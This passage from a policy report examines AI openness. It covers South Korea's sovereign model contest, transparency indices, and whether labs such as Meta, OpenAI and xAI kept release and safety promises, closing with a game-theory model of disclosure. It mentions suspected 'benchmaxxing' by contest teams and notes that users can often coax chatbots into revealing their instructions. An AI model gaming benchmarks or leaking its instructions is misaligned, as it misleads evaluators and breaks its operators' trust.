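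As an easier check, the teams could have deposited a hash of a checkpoint with the ministry every week, then handed over the checkpoints the ministry picked at random. This would have made it hard to invent a training history afterwards, though it would not have proved where the data came from.

### How open was the ministry?

The ministry had four places in the second stage but only three teams left, so it recruited another start-up, Motif Technologies. Motif promised to release its weights, code and optimisation libraries for commercial use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"*. In return, Motif got 768 B200 GPUs and money for data.

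All four teams put technical material on Hugging Face, and *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) compared it before the result. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, though its model had the best score on a widely used international index. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user tests for 25. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessments and 5 on user tests. Motif therefore led by at most 4 points on benchmarks and could have trailed by up to 7.4 points in the other two categories.

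Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif complained in a formal objection that the scoring formula had shrunk its index lead over LG from 16 points (47 against 31) to about 4. But the index counted for 25 points, and 16% of 25 is 4, so the formula seems only to have rescaled the scores. The ministry also said the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance.

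Motif's request for an explanation was much stronger. It wanted to know its detailed scores, why the experts had ranked the models as they did, and whether users knew whose model they were testing. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported on 20 August that the ministry had released some scores after criticism, but a week later the ministry was still withholding each team's results, saying that publishing them could harm the companies. That concern is reasonable for a private customer choosing a supplier, but less convincing from a ministry that is spending public money and has asked the same companies to be open.

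The teams also faced suspicions of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on particular tests. The American data company AfterQuery had reportedly approached participants with an offer to raise their scores. The index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. But people in the industry pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which don't show what the model was trained on (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*). A funder could make access to the training data a condition of the grant.

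### Asking users to give something back

Reciprocity can also run from the people who use shared data to the people who provide it. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licences on Wikipedia and many other shared works, proposed a system called CC signals. The holder of a large collection, such as an archive, would attach a machine-readable notice telling AI developers what it expects in return for using the collection. The draft offered four choices:

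- credit
- credit, plus money or other help for the holder
- credit, plus a contribution to the wider community that the developer benefits from
- credit, plus an open AI system

The draft mentioned the Open Source AI Definition and the two higher classes of the Model Openness Framework as possible standards for the last of these. SwaFlow would qualify, but Kimi K3, which companies around the world download, would not.

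CC signals are not licences, and their legal force depends on the country. EU law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means, so a court there might treat a signal as a conditional opt-out. In the United States, a developer whose training is fair use doesn't need the holder's permission and could ignore the signal. Creative Commons hopes developers will respect the signals as a social norm, as most search engines respect robots.txt. But AI developers may have less reason to comply, because a search engine depends on websites for years, while a developer may need to copy an archive only once.

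Share-alike licences are legally binding, but only on developers who need a licence to use the material. Creative Commons licences don't apply where an exception to copyright already permits the use, so if training on Wikipedia is fair use, the developer doesn't have to accept the share-alike condition. If it isn't, a developer who trained on several share-alike collections could face contradictory duties, because one common licence requires adapted works to allow commercial use and another requires them to forbid it. No single licence for the model could satisfy both if the model counts as an adaptation of both collections.

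A public body that hands over data directly is in a better position, because it can make the developer sign a contract that applies whether or not training infringes copyright. The Korean government, for example, could have used such a contract to attach a release duty to its broadcast video. The contract would bind only the developer who signed it, so it would have to require that developer to impose the same terms on anyone it passes the data to.

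### Access to subsidised infrastructure

A government could also attach conditions to its support for data centres. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure, but softened the remark after criticism. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that any such support should oblige the owners to serve everyone on fair and equal terms.

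Its model is the American railways. From 1862 Congress gave railway companies land and cheap loans, and secured low rates for the government's own freight. Farmers in towns with a single line got no such protection. They sometimes paid twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as other customers paid for a longer trip on a competitive route. Congress didn't create a regulator to stop this discrimination until 1887.

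The railway comparison is a useful warning about timing, since a government has the most bargaining power before it pays. It describes the market less well, because a farmer could not move the farm to another railway, whereas a start-up can often rent chips from a different cloud company, even in another country. The case for equal access is therefore strongest when chips are scarce, or when the owner of a data centre also sells models and could keep the best chips from its competitors.

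Unlike the other conditions, equal access does not require anyone to publish anything. A lab could rent out half its subsidised data centre at fair prices and keep every model it trained there secret.

### Would conditions drive away the best labs?

The Korean contest offers little evidence for the objection that strong companies will refuse public support if it comes with duties to publish, leaving governments to fund weak ones. Although the ministry favoured open-source plans, ten teams competed for the first five places, including several of the country's largest technology companies. Naver declined to compete again after it was disqualified for failing the originality test, but there is no sign that it objected to openness.

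American companies also valued free time on public supercomputers. In the Council on Competitiveness's *High Performance Computing* (2009), industrial users of INCITE all described it as a chance to run larger simulations or to test how far their software could scale. The council interviewed only companies that had received awards, so it could not learn how many others had stayed away.

The biggest labs stay away mainly because public schemes offer them too little. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) valued the chips for each third-stage Korean team at about 40 billion won for six months, or roughly $30 million. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 B200s would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. The 350,000 H100s that Meta said in 2024 it was buying could do the same work in a little over a day. A company with that many chips would have no reason to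 accept conditions for 1,000 more, and removing the conditions would not persuade it to join.

The objection becomes more serious as the sums grow. South Korea originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, a target that rose whenever those models improved. In October 2026 the government announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the project is expected to provide 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and that companies must match the state's investment with private money. Private investors who contribute that much may well resist having to give the model away.

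### Private products from public money

The opposite complaint is that the conditions are too weak and taxpayers end up paying for products that companies sell. Asilla plans to add its publicly supported model to the security system it already sells to shopping centres and office buildings. In Korea, Upstage published its model's weights but, according to Kim, does not disclose its training code. Other companies can therefore build on the model but can't easily learn how to train a new one.

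The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists the government grants for chips and data with their project numbers, so the state's contribution is easy to trace. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage's next model solved 70.4% of the problems in a well-known programming test, up from 15.4%. The public support seems to have contributed to this gain, but it can't explain all of it, because developers everywhere improved during those months.

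Defenders of these programmes can also point out that selling a product is often the quickest way to get it to people. The Korean ministry clearly agrees, since it praised SK Telecom for its large-scale commercial deployments. But although openness had counted in a team's favour when the ministry chose the contestants, it was not one of the three scoring categories in the later rounds. A team that wanted to stay in the competition therefore had more reason to spend its last month on a popular app than on documenting its training data.

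INCITE avoids the problem by charging companies the full cost of secret work. South Korea is trying a different solution for its frontier project. The state will buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public can eventually share in the profits. A state fund had already approved an investment of 560 billion won in Upstage, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Taking shares in a company addresses the complaint about profit, but it weakens the state's interest in openness. A government that owns part of a company earns more if customers have to pay for the model than if they can download it for free. The government could still require the company to release the model after a fixed period of exclusive sales, though a year-old model may be worth little to anyone except researchers.

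Experts also doubt that South Korea needs both programmes. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes a professor who expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists. The ministry expects to name the two finalists of the original contest in February 2027 and has promised each 1,000 GPUs throughout that year. The finalists may join the frontier project or keep adapting their own models for industry. If they join, the government will have to decide whether their 2025 open-source promises also cover the new models.

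## Whether labs have kept their promises

Nobody keeps a complete record of what AI labs have promised and what they did afterwards. Researchers have instead scored companies on what they publish. These scores cover many promises at once but rarely prove that a company broke a particular one. A single promise with a date, such as Elon Musk's announcement that xAI would release an old model "next week", is much easier to judge.

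### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find faults, and publish reports on their models. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo these commitments.

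Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording. They scored each of the 16 companies on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

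A zero on an indicator means the team found no good public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have strong defences but not disclose them, to avoid helping thieves. When Wan and colleagues asked 13 companies about this for their 2025 transparency index, eight described their measures against theft, some for the first time. Part of the earlier low score was therefore probably due to companies not disclosing measures they had.

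The average score of 34% for third-party reporting is harder to excuse. This commitment was mainly about paying outsiders who report faults, which only works if they know about the reward. Eight companies still scored zero.

Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a government consortium. It was unclear whether anyone shared information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for giving the government non-public information.

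A company can deserve a point without the pledge having changed what it did. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but would have done so anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their existing practices fitted the commitments better.

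### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The companies it covers, the questions it uses and how answers are collected have changed between editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who collected the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
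| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies publish information for the first time in the reports they prepared for the index. On average, each company did so for about 17 questions. Scores lost most of that gain in the 2025 edition. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta fell by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. But IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer from 56 to 72.

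Much of the 17-point fall in the average came from a change in which companies were scored. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell only from about 55 to 49, or about six points. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged less than 22. Of the nine returning companies, seven lost an average of almost 15 points, while IBM and Writer gained.

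Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Another 55 were new, and the team rewrote the rest, often to make them stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points while disclosing as much as before. It is not known how many of the 29 points Meta lost were due to these changes, but IBM gained 31 points on the same questions.

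Companies that leave the reporting to the index team also tend to score about half as much as those that submit their own reports, partly because the team can't find information that has never been public. According to Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of the fall in its score may come from its decision not to take part, although that was also a decision about transparency.

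The clearest evidence is information that companies disclosed one year and left out the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It had also explained in some detail how it caught people who misused GPT-4, but gave much less detail in its document for the later o3 model. Mistral's 2024 answers included an open-weight model, but its 2025 entry was Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. AI21 Labs withdrew its compute figures and stopped reporting the size of its training data.

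One of Meta's apparent withdrawals is less clear. In 2024 Meta reported that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million hours on H100s, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial reduction in disclosure. But a reader can put chip-hours straight into the hardware formula. At an assumed 40% utilisation:

(7.38 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

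That is the approximate total for the Llama 4 models combined. A reader could not have calculated compute from the figure of 16,000 A100s without knowing how long they ran. Meta's newer answer is arguably more useful on this point.

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with a standard sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons for withholding information, arguing that a compute figure, combined with details of the design and the training data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help people attack its models. Neither company had promised to answer every question, so a low score is evidence that a company is secretive but doesn't show that it acted in bad faith.

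A 2026 edition of the index does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It would be the first to show whether the EU's power to fine companies, which took effect in August, has made them more open.

### The scorecards of 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Overall, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three did somewhat better on sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No other company got more than a D+ in that category.

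These grades are weak evidence about most of the promises discussed so far. None of the ten indicators for information sharing covers training data, compute or the release of weights. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company could lose credit simply for disagreeing with the statement. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, got a D− for information sharing, while Anthropic got a B+ despite scoring zero for compute in the 2025 transparency index.

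The institute's experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In some cases, a pause now depends on what competitors do.

Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to see what companies publish after a model is in use. It found that the leading companies had made significant progress in reporting how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their rules. The rest of the field had made limited progress on incidents. The public therefore knows more about who uses AI and which jobs it might affect, but still doesn't know how common serious harms are. Companies report sexual images of children that users upload or generate, but there are no comparable figures for other kinds of misuse.

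A company may also be much more open about one model than another. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64%, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B came first with 38 of 42 points. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models each got 31 points, or 74%, while OpenAI scored 35% on the transparency index with o3, a closed model. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's transparency as a single quantity.

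Labs can release a model's weights without being open about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the training data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

### Safety frameworks that changed after publication

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by revising it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu followed 710 commitments through 12 of their revisions.

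Many commitments stayed the same. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakened commitments make up a little under half of all changes. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. These counts give every commitment equal weight, although losing one about when to stop training would matter more than gaining ten about paperwork.

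Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own announcement or list of changes. For 30% of the changes, the company's account did not mention even the general subject. For another 34%, it mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Readers could not properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments from these accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

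Some of the changes affected openness directly. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes did not mention this. Google DeepMind removed a number that outsiders could have checked. One of its thresholds had referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version compared it only with "historical rates", although Google DeepMind described the thresholds as sharper in its announcement.

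The exact percentages need some caution. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but matched much more closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

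### Meta, from Llama to Muse

A lab may keep a promise, keep it late or in a narrower form, rewrite it, or drop it. Averages can't show which of these happened to a particular promise. Meta has done at least three of the four.

In April 2024 Meta announced that it was still training its largest Llama 3 model, and in July it released the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in a letter published the same day that Meta was "committed to open source AI". He had already qualified this commitment in an interview that spring, saying that Meta would not release a model if it thought doing so would be irresponsible.

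Meta came under more pressure in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released open models that rivalled the best American ones, and Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April. Meta previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but apparently never released it. In July, after Meta spent heavily on a new research group, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta told reporters that its position had not changed and that it expected to train both open and closed models.

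Meta launched the first Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing its weights. On 10 August it promised the weights of version 1.2, and it published them 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Because Meta used the delay for extra safety training, the download probably differs from the version it had been offering on its own servers.

Meta says the model's licence has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", so presumably some developers have to pay. Meta published a model card straight away but said a full evaluation report would be available "soon", without giving a date.

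Meta thus kept its promise about one model, on narrower terms than an ordinary open-source licence. Its general commitment has changed much more. In July 2024 anyone could download Meta's best model, but in October 2026 Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Zuckerberg had given fair warning of this in his statements about being careful, but a company that had built its products around Llama in 2024 could reasonably have expected Meta to keep releasing its best models.

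### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total compute then tripled every year, that fifth would equal only about 2% of the total after two years. The wording also left unclear whether the team would have that capacity throughout the four years or receive it as a total spread over them.

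In May 2024 both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing several unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to 20%.

That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. But the original pledge was for one research problem. "Safety efforts" could include filters for ChatGPT and routine pre-launch tests, which OpenAI would have to run anyway. Altman's version might involve more compute, since it no longer mentions the 2023 limit, yet provide much less for the research that OpenAI had promised to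 support.

OpenAI is best described as having rewritten its promise, and if Fortune's sources were right, it had by then already failed to keep the original. It does not seem to have published figures for either version.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. The company openly changed this policy. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no information about the model's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety.

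After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On 31 March he promised an open-weight model "in the coming months". He postponed it twice, first from June until later in the summer and then in July for more safety tests. His reason for the second delay was sound, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

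OpenAI kept this promise fairly well. It released the models about four months later, which fits "the coming months", and with fewer restrictions than Meta's. The models were weaker than OpenAI's best closed ones, but Altman had not promised to match those.

### Late model cards

The White House commitments required companies to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", including the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all Gemini app users. It published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release. Critics complained that the card was short and gave little detail about dangerous abilities. Google published a fuller technical report in June, when it made the model generally available.

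Google said it had tested the model before release and had always intended to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

In practical terms, Google kept this commitment late, though it can argue that it complied because the commitment set no deadline. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and the word "experimental" meant little once millions of people had access. xAI also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which it published about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier.

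### xAI's older models

xAI kept its first promise to release a model. In March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding ideals, Musk announced that xAI would open-source Grok within the week. The weights of Grok-1 appeared six days later under the Apache 2.0 licence.

In February 2025 Musk said xAI's general policy was to release each model once its successor was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable "within a few months", and said xAI would then release Grok 2. On 6 August, when Grok 4 was already on sale, he promised to release Grok 2 the following week. xAI published the weights on 23 August, about a week late, when Grok 2 was a year old and well behind the best open models. The licence forbids using the model to train other AI models.

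The same day, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. February 2026 seems to have passed without it.

The policy is sensible in principle, because old models are useful to researchers and the company would lose few sales by releasing them. But the company decides when a successor is "fully out", so nobody else can tell exactly when it has to keep the promise.

xAI was also late with a safety document. In its draft framework of February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August.

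### Chinese labs and their best models

Chinese companies have often been more willing than American ones to release their strongest models. A ranking of the ten best models, which Mozilla reproduced in September 2026, had closed models in the top four places and open models in the next four.

DeepSeek has one of the better records. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company would not turn to closed models. This was tested in January 2025, when its R1 model made DeepSeek famous worldwide and it could probably have charged much more for access. It published R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and in March it moved its other main model, V3, to the same licence. In February it promised to release five pieces of its internal software the following week, one a day, and did. But DeepSeek has not published its training data.

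Baidu moved in the opposite direction from Meta. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models in 2024. In February 2025, with DeepSeek drawing users away, the company announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June, and it released them on that date.

Alibaba's record is mixed. It has published dozens of Qwen models, but in February 2025 it announced that it would soon release two of its largest, QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it seems to have released neither. It released the smaller QwQ-32B in March and a new generation, Qwen3, in April, so most users probably lost interest in the missing models. That September it launched the larger Qwen3-Max as a closed model. A lab can drop a promise this way without saying so, because newer models make the promised ones look out of date.

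Moonshot AI has continued to release its main models, though Kimi K3's licence is much stricter than Kimi K2's.

### Promises kept over several releases

IBM has released each generation of its main Granite language models since 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the 2025 transparency index, it was the only one of the 13 companies to provide code that lets outsiders both train and run its flagship model. IBM sells mainly to businesses and advertises its openness about training data as a reason to trust its models, so keeping the promise also helps its sales.

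Anthropic has kept a smaller promise. In August 2024 it began publishing the standing instructions it gives Claude in its apps, and said it would record changes to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was the only one of the nine companies in 2026 to share both these instructions and a full description of how its model should behave. But in 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published text left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

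Neither example required the company to give up a large competitive advantage. IBM's models are small, and determined users can often get a chatbot to reveal its instructions anyway. DeepSeek's release of R1 was a harder test because the company was giving away its best model.

### Sorting the outcomes

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, March 2024: open Grok within the week | Weights released six days later | Kept |
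| DeepSeek, February 2025: five pieces of software in a week | One released each day | Kept |
| Baidu, February 2025: open Ernie 4.5 on 30 June | Released that day | Kept |
| OpenAI, March 2025: an open-weight model "in the coming months" | Released in August after two postponements | Kept, later than first planned |
| Google, July 2023: reports on significant new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came 22 days after the model | Kept late |
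| xAI, August 2025: open Grok 2 the following week | Released about a week late, with limits on use | Kept late and narrowed |
| Meta, August 2026: the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Released after 66 days, with commercial conditions | Kept but narrowed |
| Meta, July 2024: a general commitment to open source | A mix of open and closed models, with the strongest closed | Rewritten |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of its compute for one research problem | At least 20% for "safety efforts" in general | Rewritten |
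| Alibaba, February 2025: open QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max | Apparently neither released | Dropped |
| xAI, August 2025: open Grok 3 in about six months | Apparently not released by then | Missed its date |

Several of these labels are debatable. Google would call its promise kept, and Altman would probably say the same of the compute pledge. Meta never gave a date for Muse Spark 1.2 that would make 66 days count as late. Readers also can't calculate a success rate from the table, because journalists and researchers write about dramatic failures and famous models, and hardly anyone records routine releases that arrive on time.

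Labs have a fairly good record of keeping promises to release a particular model, even under pressure from competitors. Outsiders can easily check these promises by seeing whether the weights are available to download. OpenAI's compute pledge was probably worth more than most of the releases, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it OpenAI delivered. Even the labs that fully kept their promises had promised only weights or software, and none of the models in the table came with its training data.

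## Why promises weaken and what makes them hold

A lab's interests can change between when it makes a promise and when it has to keep it. Meta committed to open models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Two years later it had a stronger model that it preferred to keep closed.

### Why labs become more secretive

The most obvious pressure on these promises is the risk of copying. A lab may run hundreds of failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a rival that reads about the method can skip them all. The proportions of a data mix or the code for post-training could save the rival months. Secrecy offers only partial protection, because rivals can still distil a model by querying it through ordinary accounts.

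Disclosure can also help people who want to sue, as Meta found after it named Books3 in its first LLaMA paper. A safety report could help them too if it showed that a company knew about a fault before launch. If a lab publishes nothing, plaintiffs have to find the evidence themselves, so lawyers have reason to advise silence even when the lab has done nothing wrong.

Releasing a model's weights can reduce a lab's revenue. Suppose a lab spends $1 to generate a million tokens and charges $3. Once the weights are public under a permissive licence, other companies can host the model for, say, $1.20, because they don't have to recover the cost of training it. If the lab matches their price, its margin falls from $2 to 20 cents. The loss is much smaller for an old model that few customers still pay for, which may be why xAI promised to release each model only after its successor was out.

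Investors add to the pressure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Investors paying these prices will want the company to protect whatever makes its models hard to copy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that voluntary safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the people who finance billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate limits on their returns.

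A stock listing can also make a company more open about its finances and the risks it faces, because it has to publish both and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. But securities law exists to protect investors, so a researcher would probably find little in a prospectus about training data. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

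Safety is the hardest reason for withholding information to judge, because a lab can cite it sincerely or as a pretext. Instructions for removing a model's safeguards would help attackers, but the number of tokens it was trained on would hardly help them. A lab that worries about misuse can withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest, or show everything to a government tester. If it does neither, its safety justification looks weak.

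Caution is also more believable when it costs the lab money. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic presumably loses sales as a result, though the pause doesn't stop it from using the models itself.

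### When openness pays

Some labs gain more from openness than they lose. A lab that trails the leaders has few customers to protect, and releasing a free model can attract developers who build tools for it and find its faults. A free model also puts pressure on the leaders' prices. Nvidia benefits from open models because whoever runs them needs chips, and IBM benefits because it sells businesses the software and services around its models. These companies might publish much the same material even without a promise.

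Openness can help with hiring too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, but his account is plausible in a field where the best researchers can choose their employer.

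These rewards may not last. A lab that catches up with the leaders then has customers to protect. So before relying on a lab's promise, it is worth asking what the lab sells and whether it would still want to keep the promise if its next model were the best in the world.

### A game between two labs

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can explain how two labs that would both prefer openness end up keeping secrets. Suppose they decide every few months whether to disclose their test results and methods to each other. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with Lab A's first.

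| | Lab B discloses | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, Lab A does better by withholding, whether or not Lab B discloses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if B withholds. Lab B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disclosed.

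Repeated interaction makes disclosure possible. Suppose each lab discloses until it finds that the other has withheld, and then withholds forever. Let w be the weight a lab gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, so that a payoff two rounds away has weight w², and so on.

- Disclosing in every round is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w).
- Withholding from now on is worth 4 + w + w² + … = 4 + w ÷ (1 − w).

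Disclosing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + w, or w ≥ 1/3, so even fairly impatient labs would keep disclosing.

If nobody notices the withholding for four rounds, the withholder gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every round after that. Disclosing is then at least as good only if 3 ≥ 4(1 − w⁴) + w⁴, so w⁴ must be at least 1/3 and w at least about 0.76. A lab with a weight of 0.5 would disclose if its rival noticed at once, because disclosing is worth 6 and withholding 5. With the four-round delay, withholding is worth about 7.6, so the same lab would withhold.

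Labs that find out quickly about each other's behaviour can sustain openness with much less patience. This matters in AI because the weight a lab gives to future rounds also reflects how likely the game is to continue. If a lab sees a 30% chance in each round that one company will pull so far ahead that its rivals' reactions no longer matter, that weight can't exceed 0.7. The lab would then disclose if its rival could detect withholding at once, but not if detection took four rounds. Ease of detection also helps explain why labs have a better record on releasing model weights, which anyone can check, than OpenAI has on its compute pledge.

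A fine changes the choice more directly. A lab never gains more than 1 unit per round by withholding, so if it is sure to be caught, a fine of more than 1 unit makes disclosure the better choice even in a single round. If inspectors catch only one case in four, the fine has to exceed 4 units.

The model's payoffs are invented, and it has only two equally matched labs, whereas in reality there are more and their strengths differ. A company that sells chips might gain from being the only one to disclose, contrary to the payoffs in the table. Labs may also disagree about whether a vague report counts as disclosure, and punishing a rival forever for a late report would be absurd. Mutual secrecy is also stable in the model, however patient the labs are, because neither gains by disclosing alone. The public is not a player, although it loses information when one lab punishes another by withholding.

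### Anthropic's conditional promises

Some promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now depend on what rivals do. The first version, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

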